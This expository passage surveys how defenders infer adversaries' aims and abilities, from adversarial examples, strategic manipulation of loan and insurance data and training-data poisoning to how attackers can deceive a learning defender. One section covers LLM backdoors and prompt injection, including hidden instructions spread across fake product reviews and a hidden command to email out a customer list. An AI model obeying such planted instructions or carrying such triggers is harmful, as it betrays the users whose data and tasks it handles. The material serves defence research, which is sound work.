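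The defender knew how many targets each class had. To fill in the matrix, the defender counted the estimates for each true class and kept the most frequent ones.

On a standard model, both methods found the right target at least 98.9% of the time and recovered the whole matrix. The model was so easy to fool that the attackers nearly always got the class they wanted. The results for an adversarially trained model were quite different:

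| Targets per class | Right target, from predictions | Matrix entries recovered, from predictions | Both measures, from perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 90.0% | 100% |
| 2 | 71.4% | 85.0% | 100% |
| 3 | 85.8% | 76.7% | 100% |

Many attacks on this model missed their target and made it output some other wrong class. The first measure excludes attacks that left the model's label correct. With one target per class, the defender misread nearly half of the attacks but still recovered 90% of the matrix, because the right target was usually the most common output.

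The perfect scores for perturbations depend on the defender having the clean image and simulating the attacks on the same model that the attacker used. Choi and colleagues' good results for the objective matrix W seem to have depended on similar information.

#### Targets that attackers rarely try

With more targets per class, the defender identified more of the individual targets from predictions but recovered less of the matrix. Ehrenberg and colleagues explain that an attacker with three targets probably has at least one easy one and mostly pursues it. These attacks are easy to interpret but provide little evidence about the harder targets.

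Suppose an attacker gains 1 if the model classifies a cat as a dog and 10 if it classifies the cat as a truck, but the chance of success is 90% for "dog" and 5% for "truck". The expected gains are 0.9 and 0.5, so the attacker always tries for "dog". A defender who knows these chances can infer only that "truck" is worth at most 18 times as much as "dog" to the attacker, and it might be worth nothing.

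The attackers in the experiment can't have been this single-minded, since the defender recovered every target from the perturbations. They must have sometimes tried the hard targets and failed, and the predictions didn't show those attempts.

Some attackers may instead try their most valuable target first and move down the list until an attack works. Ehrenberg and colleagues point out that the result then depends only on how the attacker ranks the targets, so an attacker who values two targets at 1 and 0.9 behaves like one who values them at 1 and 0.1.

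### Benefits and costs

How much an attacker wants something matters too, especially when the attacker is an ordinary person altering their own details to get a loan or avoid a tax audit. Research on strategic classification usually assigns each change a cost, such as effort, money or the risk of a penalty, instead of setting a fixed limit on the changes such people can make. It assumes they choose the change with the largest benefit minus cost.

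*Strategic Classification* (2015), by Hardt and colleagues, presents this as a game between a Jury, which publishes a classifier, and a Contestant, who responds by altering their features. The Jury knows the cost of every change in advance. The overview *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) generally assumes that the decision-maker knows people's benefits and costs and lacks only their original features. SHERLOC addresses nearly the reverse problem, in which the defender has the clean input and has to infer facts about the attacker.

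A defender who doesn't know the costs can learn something about them from revealed preference. This idea from economics is that people's choices show which options they thought were worth the cost. Suppose a loan applicant has a 27% chance of approval. A forged payslip would raise it to 77%, and adding a forged bank statement would raise it to 87%. Each forgery costs the applicant c in money and risk, and the loan is worth B to them. If they forge only the payslip, then

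0.5B ≥ c and 0.1B ≤ c

so the loan is worth between 2 and 10 times as much as a forgery costs. The values could be $1,000 and $200, or $100,000 and $20,000, and the lender can't tell which.

Even these bounds depend on the applicant's knowledge and capability. If the applicant didn't know that the lender reads bank statements, or couldn't forge one, the loan could be worth far more than ten times the cost.

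*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) allows for people's poor choices by assuming that they consider a short list of possible changes, including no change, and choose the better ones more often. It uses pairs of original and altered features to estimate four parameters of a utility function based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. The paper reports reliable estimates from real people's behaviour, but the method requires the original features.

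#### Learning without inferring the costs

A defender may be able to make good decisions without working out anyone's benefits or costs. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) studies a defender who publishes a new linear classifier in each round. Someone responds by altering their features, at a cost that only they know. The defender sees the altered features, later learns the true label, and adjusts the classifier.

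The measure of success is the difference between the defender's total loss and that of the best single classifier in hindsight, given that people would have responded differently to that classifier. For a broad family of costs, the average difference shrinks towards zero. This is enough for a lender who wants few bad loans, but it doesn't help an investigator who wants to know what motivated a particular applicant.

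#### Measuring costs by setting the benefit

If the defender knows the benefit, they can infer the cost from people's behaviour. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, did this by paying people to change their behaviour. In their model, a person earns βᵀα for a change α and pays a cost of ½αᵀCα. The best change is then

α = C⁻¹β

This C has the same form as the matrix in the Mahalanobis limit, but it penalizes changes instead of capping them. An experimenter who chooses β and observes α can work out C.

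The experiment involved 1,557 people in Kenya, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. Weeks without rewards showed their normal behaviour. In other weeks they received randomly chosen offers, such as 3 shillings for each text they sent. Each extra cent of reward per text led to about 24.5 more texts, while each extra cent per person called during working hours led to calls to 0.5 more people. In this model, changing the number of people called is therefore about 49 times as costly as changing the number of texts by the same amount.

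Björkegren and colleagues also found that people vary widely in how easily they can change their behaviour, with someone at the 90th percentile finding it 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

A lender can change how much income counts towards the score and see how far stated incomes move, even though it can't choose what a loan is worth to an applicant. This would let it work out the cost of overstating income relative to the value of a loan, as long as applicants noticed the change.

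#### Comparing attackers

Inferring which attacker is most willing to cheat can be easier than measuring how willing each one is. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, consider US health insurers, whom the government pays more for patients with more diagnoses. Extraneous diagnoses cost taxpayers over $12 billion a year. In the model, an insurer chooses a reporting rate d to maximise

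payment(d) − λ × cost(d − true rate)

An insurer with a low λ is more willing to exaggerate. The defender sees only the reported rate, and Chang and colleagues prove that this rate gives no more than a lower bound on λ.

In their example, the payment equals d and the cost is the square of the exaggeration. One insurer has a λ of 10 and reports that 10% of its patients have the condition, when the true rate is 5%. Another has a λ of 30 and reports 13.7%, when the true rate is 12%. Without knowing the true rates, the defender can infer only that λ is at least 5 for the first insurer and at least 3.7 for the second. Ranking them by these lower bounds would make the more honest insurer look worse.

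The solution is to estimate what both insurers would report for the same patients. With the healthier patients, the second insurer would report only 6.7%. Chang and colleagues prove that this comparison ranks the insurers correctly if they face the same payments and cost function, and if the patients' records include everything relevant that differs between the two groups.

They tested this on 20 simulated insurers with very different patients. Seven audits guided by the best version of the method caught, on average, 86% of the five worst offenders, compared with 52% for a method that looks for unusual records. They also ranked US states using Medicare claims. States that ranked as worse offenders tended to have more for-profit healthcare providers, but the strongest correlation was only 0.29. The method treats every unexplained difference as cheating, so doctors who are better at finding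 diabetes would look dishonest.

### The target of poisoned training data

An attacker who poisons training data often wants to change one prediction. For example, a retailer might want a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. Such an attack hardly changes the model's overall accuracy, so the defender may know that something is wrong with the data without knowing which prediction the attacker wanted to change.

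In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) look for the target by measuring how much each training example contributed to each prediction. If an attacker can add only a few examples, those examples must influence the target unusually strongly, whereas most other predictions depend on many examples that each contribute weakly.

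An example's gradient determines how training on it changes the model. If a training example's gradient points the same way as a new input's, training on the example makes the model more confident in its label for the input. A standard measure of influence therefore takes the dot product of the two gradients at several points during training and adds up the results.

This measure tends to miss poisoned examples. Models often learn them quickly, after which their gradients become tiny and they seem to have no influence. Hammoudeh and Lowd showed this by adding 150 handwritten zeros, labelled as aeroplanes, to 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes. The model then classified every new zero as an aeroplane, but none of the four existing methods consistently ranked the added zeros as the five most influential examples. Dividing each gradient by its length solved the problem. The influence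 of training example i becomes

Σₜ ηₜ (gᵢ · g) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖g‖)

where gᵢ and g are the gradients of the example and the input at saved point t, and ηₜ is the size of the training step. (The original also divides by a constant.)

To find the target, the defender:

1. computes the influence of every training example on each input they are worried about;
2. subtracts the median influence for that input and divides by a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect;
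3. scores the input by its κth largest result, where κ is a small number chosen in advance;
4. ranks the inputs by score.

The input at the top is the most likely target, and the label the model gives it is the one the attacker wanted.

In one test, 50 poisoned sentences among more than 67,000 made a language model misjudge whether a chosen film review was positive. For six of the eight reviews tested, the true target ranked first in every trial. In a second test, 50 subtly altered photographs among 25,000 made a model mislabel one chosen photograph. Each trial in this test was scored as 1 divided by the target's rank, so second place scored 0.5. The average score was 0.83, compared with about 0.01 for a random order. A variant that adjusts each layer of the network separately did slightly better on the reviews but averaged only 0.48 on the photographs, so the choice of variant can matter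 a lot.

The defender can then remove the most influential examples and retrain the model until the target's label changes. This stopped all the attacks on the targets analysed, and on average removed less than 1% of the clean data. But a changed label is only weak evidence that the input was a target, because Hammoudeh and Lowd also found that removing influential clean examples could make a model mislabel borderline inputs that nobody had attacked.

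The method can find a target only if it is among the inputs the defender checks. It may also miss an attack that uses fewer than κ examples, or one that makes up about 10% of the data. When the attacker tried to make the altered photographs look less influential, the average score fell from 0.86 to 0.78.

### Backdoors and injected instructions

Some attackers poison training data to create a backdoor, so that the model gives a chosen response whenever a trigger phrase appears. The defender wants to know the response as well as the trigger. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) trains a text classifier on the suspect data and identifies the attacker's chosen label from how the poisoned examples behave during training. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write triggers that produce that label.

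Inferring what the attacker wants is harder when the attacked model can write any text, because there is no short list of labels to check. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) tests candidate responses and searches for a phrase that triggers each one. The search has to exclude words that naturally lead to the response. For example, "awful" makes a negative verdict on a film more likely even if nobody has tampered with the model. The approach also requires the defender to include the attacker's intended response among the candidates.

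The aim is often easier to find in a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. *PromptLocate* (2025) describes a method for finding the hidden passage. In one test, the attacker spread a passage over three fake product reviews, asking which of two sentences complained about poor quality, so that a model summarising the reviews would answer "poor quality". The question is harmless by itself, and the aim becomes clear only when the defender considers where the answer would appear. *TracLLM* (2025) can find the text responsible for a known wrong answer, but the defender still has to work out why someone wanted that answer.

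*PromptSleuth* (2025) uses a language model to summarise the intention of each prompt in two to five words, such as "send email". This removes the padding and odd spellings that attackers use to avoid filters. But some attackers hide the instruction itself. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes an attack on Claude's computer-use feature with an obfuscated harmful command, which an analyst would have to decode before summarising it.

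Even a clear instruction may not reveal why the attacker gave it. If hidden text instructs a model to email a customer list to an outside address, the defender knows what the attacker wanted the model to do, but a business rival or a security researcher could have written the text.

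## Using an inferred attacker in defence, and attackers who mislead

A defender who can't tell why someone attacked may still be able to predict their next attack and prepare for it. The most direct way is adversarial regularisation, which means training the model to resist a specified attacker as well as to fit the data. A common version chooses the model f that minimises the average, over the training examples, of

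L(f(x), y) + μ L(f(x + α(x)), y)

Here y is the right answer for the input x, L measures the model's error, and α(x) is the specified attacker's best attack on x. The weight μ sets how much attacked inputs count. The defender uses the inferred K, C and O to compute α(x) for every training example.

Suppose a lender has inferred that applicants overstate their income by up to 2 and understate their debt by up to 0.5. It copies its records of past borrowers, makes those changes to the copies, labels each copy by whether the borrower repaid, and trains a new model on the originals and the copies. The new model will tend to rely less on stated income and more on features that applicants can't change. This reduces accuracy, because honest applicants' incomes are useful information. The lender therefore loses accuracy unnecessarily if it assumes too strong an attacker, and remains open to some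 manipulation if it assumes too weak a one.

### How much an inferred attacker helps

In their later paper, Choi and colleagues regularised models against the inferred attacker, the true attacker, and a baseline attacker that represents what the defender knew before seeing any attacks. The improvement from the baseline to the true attacker is the headroom. The defence gain is the share of it that the inferred attacker achieves:

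gain = (D_inferred − D_baseline) / (D_true − D_baseline)

D is the effectiveness of the defence. If D is 0.50 with the baseline attacker, 0.60 with the true attacker and 0.58 with the inferred attacker, the gain is 0.8.

For the energy data, the headroom is measured in R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the model explains. For the other datasets, it is measured in the probability the model gives to the right class. The last column is the headroom multiplied by the gain.

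| Inferred component | Model and data | Headroom | Defence gain | Improvement over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | Linear, energy | 0.14 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.14 |
| K | Linear, digits | 0.065 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.06 |
| K | Linear, breast tumours | 0.04 | 0.89–0.99 | 0.04 |
| K | Polynomial, digits | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| O | Polynomial, digits | 0.02–0.03 | 0.72–1.05 | 0.01–0.03 |

The linear result on digits is the most striking. The recovery score for K was close to zero, which means the defender had learned almost nothing about the attacker's actual beliefs, yet the defender got nearly all the protection that perfect information would have given. But that protection raised the probability of the right class by only about six percentage points, and most of the other improvements were smaller.

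A small headroom also makes the ratio unstable. With a headroom of 0.02, a difference of 0.001 in effectiveness changes the gain by 0.05. The gain of 1.05 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the inferred attacker was a better guide than the true one.

For objectives, the control that received the same structural information but no attacks gained only 0.15 to 0.20, so most of the benefit came from the attacks.

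They couldn't judge defences based on inferred capability, because the headroom was generally below 0.02. In those settings, training with the baseline guess about capability already worked nearly as well as training with the truth. If the headroom is 0.005 and chance can move the result by the same amount in either direction, a perfect inference could score anything from 0 to 2. The baseline guess may not work as well for real attackers, who often can't change some features.

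The gains were also measured for defenders who had to infer only one of the attacker's knowledge, capability and objective. A defender who has to infer all three may do worse, and the published results don't show by how much.

### When the wrong attacker is good enough

Adversarial regularisation uses the attacker's parameters only to compute attacks. If two attackers would make the same change to every training example, training against either gives the same hardened model. A defender could therefore train against any of the three attackers who share the attack (0.894, 0.447) and get the same result.

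However, retraining changes the model, which can remove the similarity between the three attackers that the defence relied on. The defence will work as planned if an attacker keeps using the old source model, because the attack will stay the same. But an attacker who learns about the new model will compute a new attack, and the three attackers may then behave quite differently, as they did when the defender's model doubled the second feature.

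Choi and colleagues treat the attacker's K as a fixed set of parameters, so their gains are best read as protection against an attacker who doesn't update their beliefs. Against an attacker who does, it matters much more which component was unusual, because a mistaken belief may disappear once the attacker studies the new model, while an unusual aim or limit will probably remain.

A change in the attacker's abilities can have the same effect. While a lender checks addresses, it doesn't need to know why the loan applicant didn't alter the number of years at their current address. If it stops checking, an applicant who wanted to overstate the figure will start doing so.

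### Changing the model to differ from the source

A defender who has identified the source model's design can switch to a model on which the attack is less likely to work. Yao and colleagues tested this on small photographs, using projected gradient descent attacks limited to 8/255 per pixel. They gave the defender's model a different kernel size, activation function or weight sparsity from the source model's.

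| Characteristics changed | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90.7% |
| Sparsity | 10.9% | 90.6% |
| Kernel size | 31.2% | 90.4% |
| Activation function | 50.1% | 91.7% |
| Kernel size and sparsity | 34.6% | 90.1% |
| Activation function and sparsity | 51.5% | 91.8% |
| Kernel size and activation function | 63.3% | 91.1% |
| All three | 66.3% | 91.2% |

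The defence barely reduces accuracy on clean images, which is an advantage over adversarial training. Most of the benefit comes from the activation function and the kernel size. Sparsity adds little, so it matters less that it was the hardest characteristic to identify.

These figures are for changes away from the source model's actual characteristics, so they assume that the defender has identified those characteristics correctly. Occasional mistakes shouldn't do too much harm. Suppose the parsing network identifies the activation function correctly 80% of the time, and the defender picks one of the other two at random. When the network is wrong, the defender has an even chance of choosing the attacker's function, so the defender chooses it about 10% of the time. A defender who ignored the attack and picked from all three at random would choose it 33% of the time.

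The bigger weakness is that someone who can obtain a copy of the new model, or train a good substitute, can compute a fresh attack on it. The defence seems to work best against attackers who rely on one downloaded model and have little access to the defender's. It is also less useful against several attackers with different source models, because switching models to stop one attacker may help another.

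### Responses outside the model

The defender can also change the system around the model instead of the model itself. In their March paper, Choi and colleagues call this "exogenous mitigation", which includes limiting the attacker's capability. For example, a lender can demand proof of income, and a website can stop users from editing a field they have no honest reason to change. If a classifier identifies an attack method that relies on queries, the defender can limit how many queries each user makes.

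Inferring the attacker helps the defender decide which restriction is worth its cost. If the lender's real weights are the ones the loan applicant assumed, misstating both income and debt raised the applicant's predicted probability of repayment from 27% to 77%. Verifying income would have limited it to 40%, and verifying debt instead would have limited it to 65%. If the two checks cost the same, the lender should start with income, whatever the applicant wanted the money for.

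But a restriction also changes C, so it can separate attackers who used to look alike. The attack (0.894, 0.447) mostly changes the first feature, so that feature is the obvious one to verify. If the defender verifies it, the attacker with the unusual capability could still change the second feature by at most 0.447. The other two attackers could change it by 1, because they would use their whole budget on it. A defender who had wrongly inferred the unusual capability might be surprised to see the change to the second feature more than double.

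### Attackers who know that the defender is learning

The attackers considered so far choose whatever works best at the time. An attacker who knows the defender is studying them may accept a worse result now in return for a weaker defence later.

Game theorists have studied this in security games, in which a defender has too few guards for all the targets. The defender decides how often to guard each target, and the attacker observes those probabilities before choosing where to strike. Such models help schedule patrols at Los Angeles airport and for the US Coast Guard. A defender who doesn't know how much the attacker values each target can try different probabilities and see which target the attacker picks.

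*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows how an attacker can exploit this. In its example, a defender has one guard for two targets, A and B, and loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B, and nothing if the guard is at the target it attacks.

If the attacker responds honestly, the defender learns to guard A three-quarters of the time and B a quarter of the time. The attacker then expects 0.75 from either target, and the defender expects to lose 0.25 when the attacker chooses A. If the attacker instead behaves as though both targets were worth 1, the defender guards them equally. The attacker then attacks A and expects 1.5, and the defender's expected loss doubles to 0.5.

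Pretending lowers the attacker's payoff while the defender is learning. Suppose the defender tries guarding A 60% of the time and B 40%. An honest attacker would strike A and expect a payoff of 1.2, but one pretending to value the targets equally has to strike B and expects only 0.6. The attacker recovers this loss with the next attack, because the deception adds 0.75 to the payoff each time. Gan and colleagues leave such losses out of their analysis because they expect the learning to be short compared with what follows. The attacker also has to keep pretending after the learning ends, or the defender will notice.

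Gan and colleagues prove that the attacker always has an optimal deception that leads the defender to a maximin strategy, the best strategy against the worst possible attacker. The defender could have computed this strategy without observing the attacker, so the observations did not help.

Nguyen and Xu (2019), in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, independently reach the same conclusion. In their example, one guard protects three targets, and an honest attacker faces equal protection at each and expects a payoff of 1/3. By pretending, the attacker gets the defender to leave the third target completely unguarded and expects a payoff of 1. The defender's expected payoff falls from 1/3 to 0. The attacker would prefer the first target to be unguarded, since it is worth 2 to them, but no pretence achieves this because the defender has too much to lose there.

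Deception doesn't help an attacker whose gains are exactly the defender's losses, because the defender already prepares for the worst against such an attacker. Nguyen and Xu also show that the maximin result fails in games outside security. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies imitation in that wider class of games. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) looks at how a player can choose the outcome that best serves their real interests from all those they could trick a learning opponent into accepting.

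Many people who attack learned models have interests that only partly conflict with the defender's. A loan applicant, for example, wants the money and gains nothing from the lender's loss itself. Such attackers may therefore have a reason to hide what they want.

#### Making pretence expensive

In the example with two targets, a tiny adjustment spoils the deception. Suppose the defender guards A half the time but B only 49% of the time. An attacker who claims to value the targets equally should now strike B, for an expected gain of 0.51, which is less than the 0.75 they would have got by being honest. If they strike A instead, they reveal that the claim was false.

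Gan and colleagues turn this into a general method. The defender commits in advance to a policy, a rule for how to respond to each type of attacker they might appear to face. The policy's efficiency is the lowest ratio, across all true types, of the defender's payoff under the policy to the payoff they would get if an attacker of that type were honest. If the list of possible types is finite, an efficient algorithm finds the best policy, and under that policy no attacker gains by pretending to be another type. The problem is NP-hard for general games of this kind.

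When the list of attacker types is infinite or unknown, they suggest adding some randomness. The defender steers the attacker towards one of the targets the attacker appears to value equally, usually one that suits the defender. This makes no difference to an honest attacker, but a deceptive one can no longer count on reaching the target they actually prefer.

In simulations with 100 randomly generated types, the defender lost little by ignoring deception. The defender lost much more when the list always included a type whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, because every other attacker could imitate it. In that case, the best policy recovered much of the loss, and sometimes nearly all of it.

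### Misleading reverse optimisation

Choi and colleagues' experiments include no attackers who try to mislead the defender, so they don't show how well reverse optimisation would work against such attackers. The results from security games carry over only partly, because the defender in those games is unsure about the attacker's objective, whereas someone attacking a learned model could also disguise their beliefs or abilities. Nguyen and Xu compare deception to a training-time attack. The comparison fits because a defender who learns from attacks is using training data supplied by attackers.

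An attacker can sometimes disguise their objective while giving up very little gain. In the running example, the attacker could use (0.957, 0.290), which would be the best attack if the off-diagonal entry of W were 1 instead of 2. Their gain would be only 2% below the maximum, but a defender who knew everything else about them would infer that the entry is 1. To make the entry look like 0, the attacker would use (1, 0) and lose 17% of the maximum gain. The gain is nearly flat around the best attack, so a small deviation loses little, and the loss grows roughly with the square of the deviation.

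Hiding a capability usually weakens the attack more. If the loan applicant overstates their income by 1 instead of 2, the inferred limit is only half the true one, but the model's estimate of their probability of repayment drops from 77% to 60%. An attacker also can't fake an ability they lack. A defender who knows the clean input can therefore treat the largest change seen so far as the minimum the attacker can make, and allow a margin above it.

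An attacker could also mislead a defender about the source model. If they know that the defender uses Yao and colleagues' method, they could send attacks computed on a ReLU model, having already prepared others for tanh and ELU. The early attacks may still work, so the main drawback for the attacker is the extra work of preparing the others. A defender could increase that work by choosing the replacement model from many designs instead of three.

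In the March version of reverse optimisation, a suspicious defender can increase λ, the weight of the prior. This helps with a single odd attack, but a hundred attacks that all point to the same false attacker could easily outweigh a sensible prior, because consistent deception doesn't average out as random noise does. It may be safer to regularise the model against both the inferred attacker and a stronger one, and accept some loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

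The defender can also test the inferred attacker by changing the model slightly, much as the defender in the security game adjusted the guards. Suppose the new model doubles the second feature, and the attacker who pretends that the off-diagonal entry of W is 0 learns this. To keep up the pretence, they have to switch from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which gives them a gain of 8, compared with 10.8 for their real best attack. The pretence now reduces their gain by 26% instead of 17%. Any other response would show the defender that the inferred objective was wrong.
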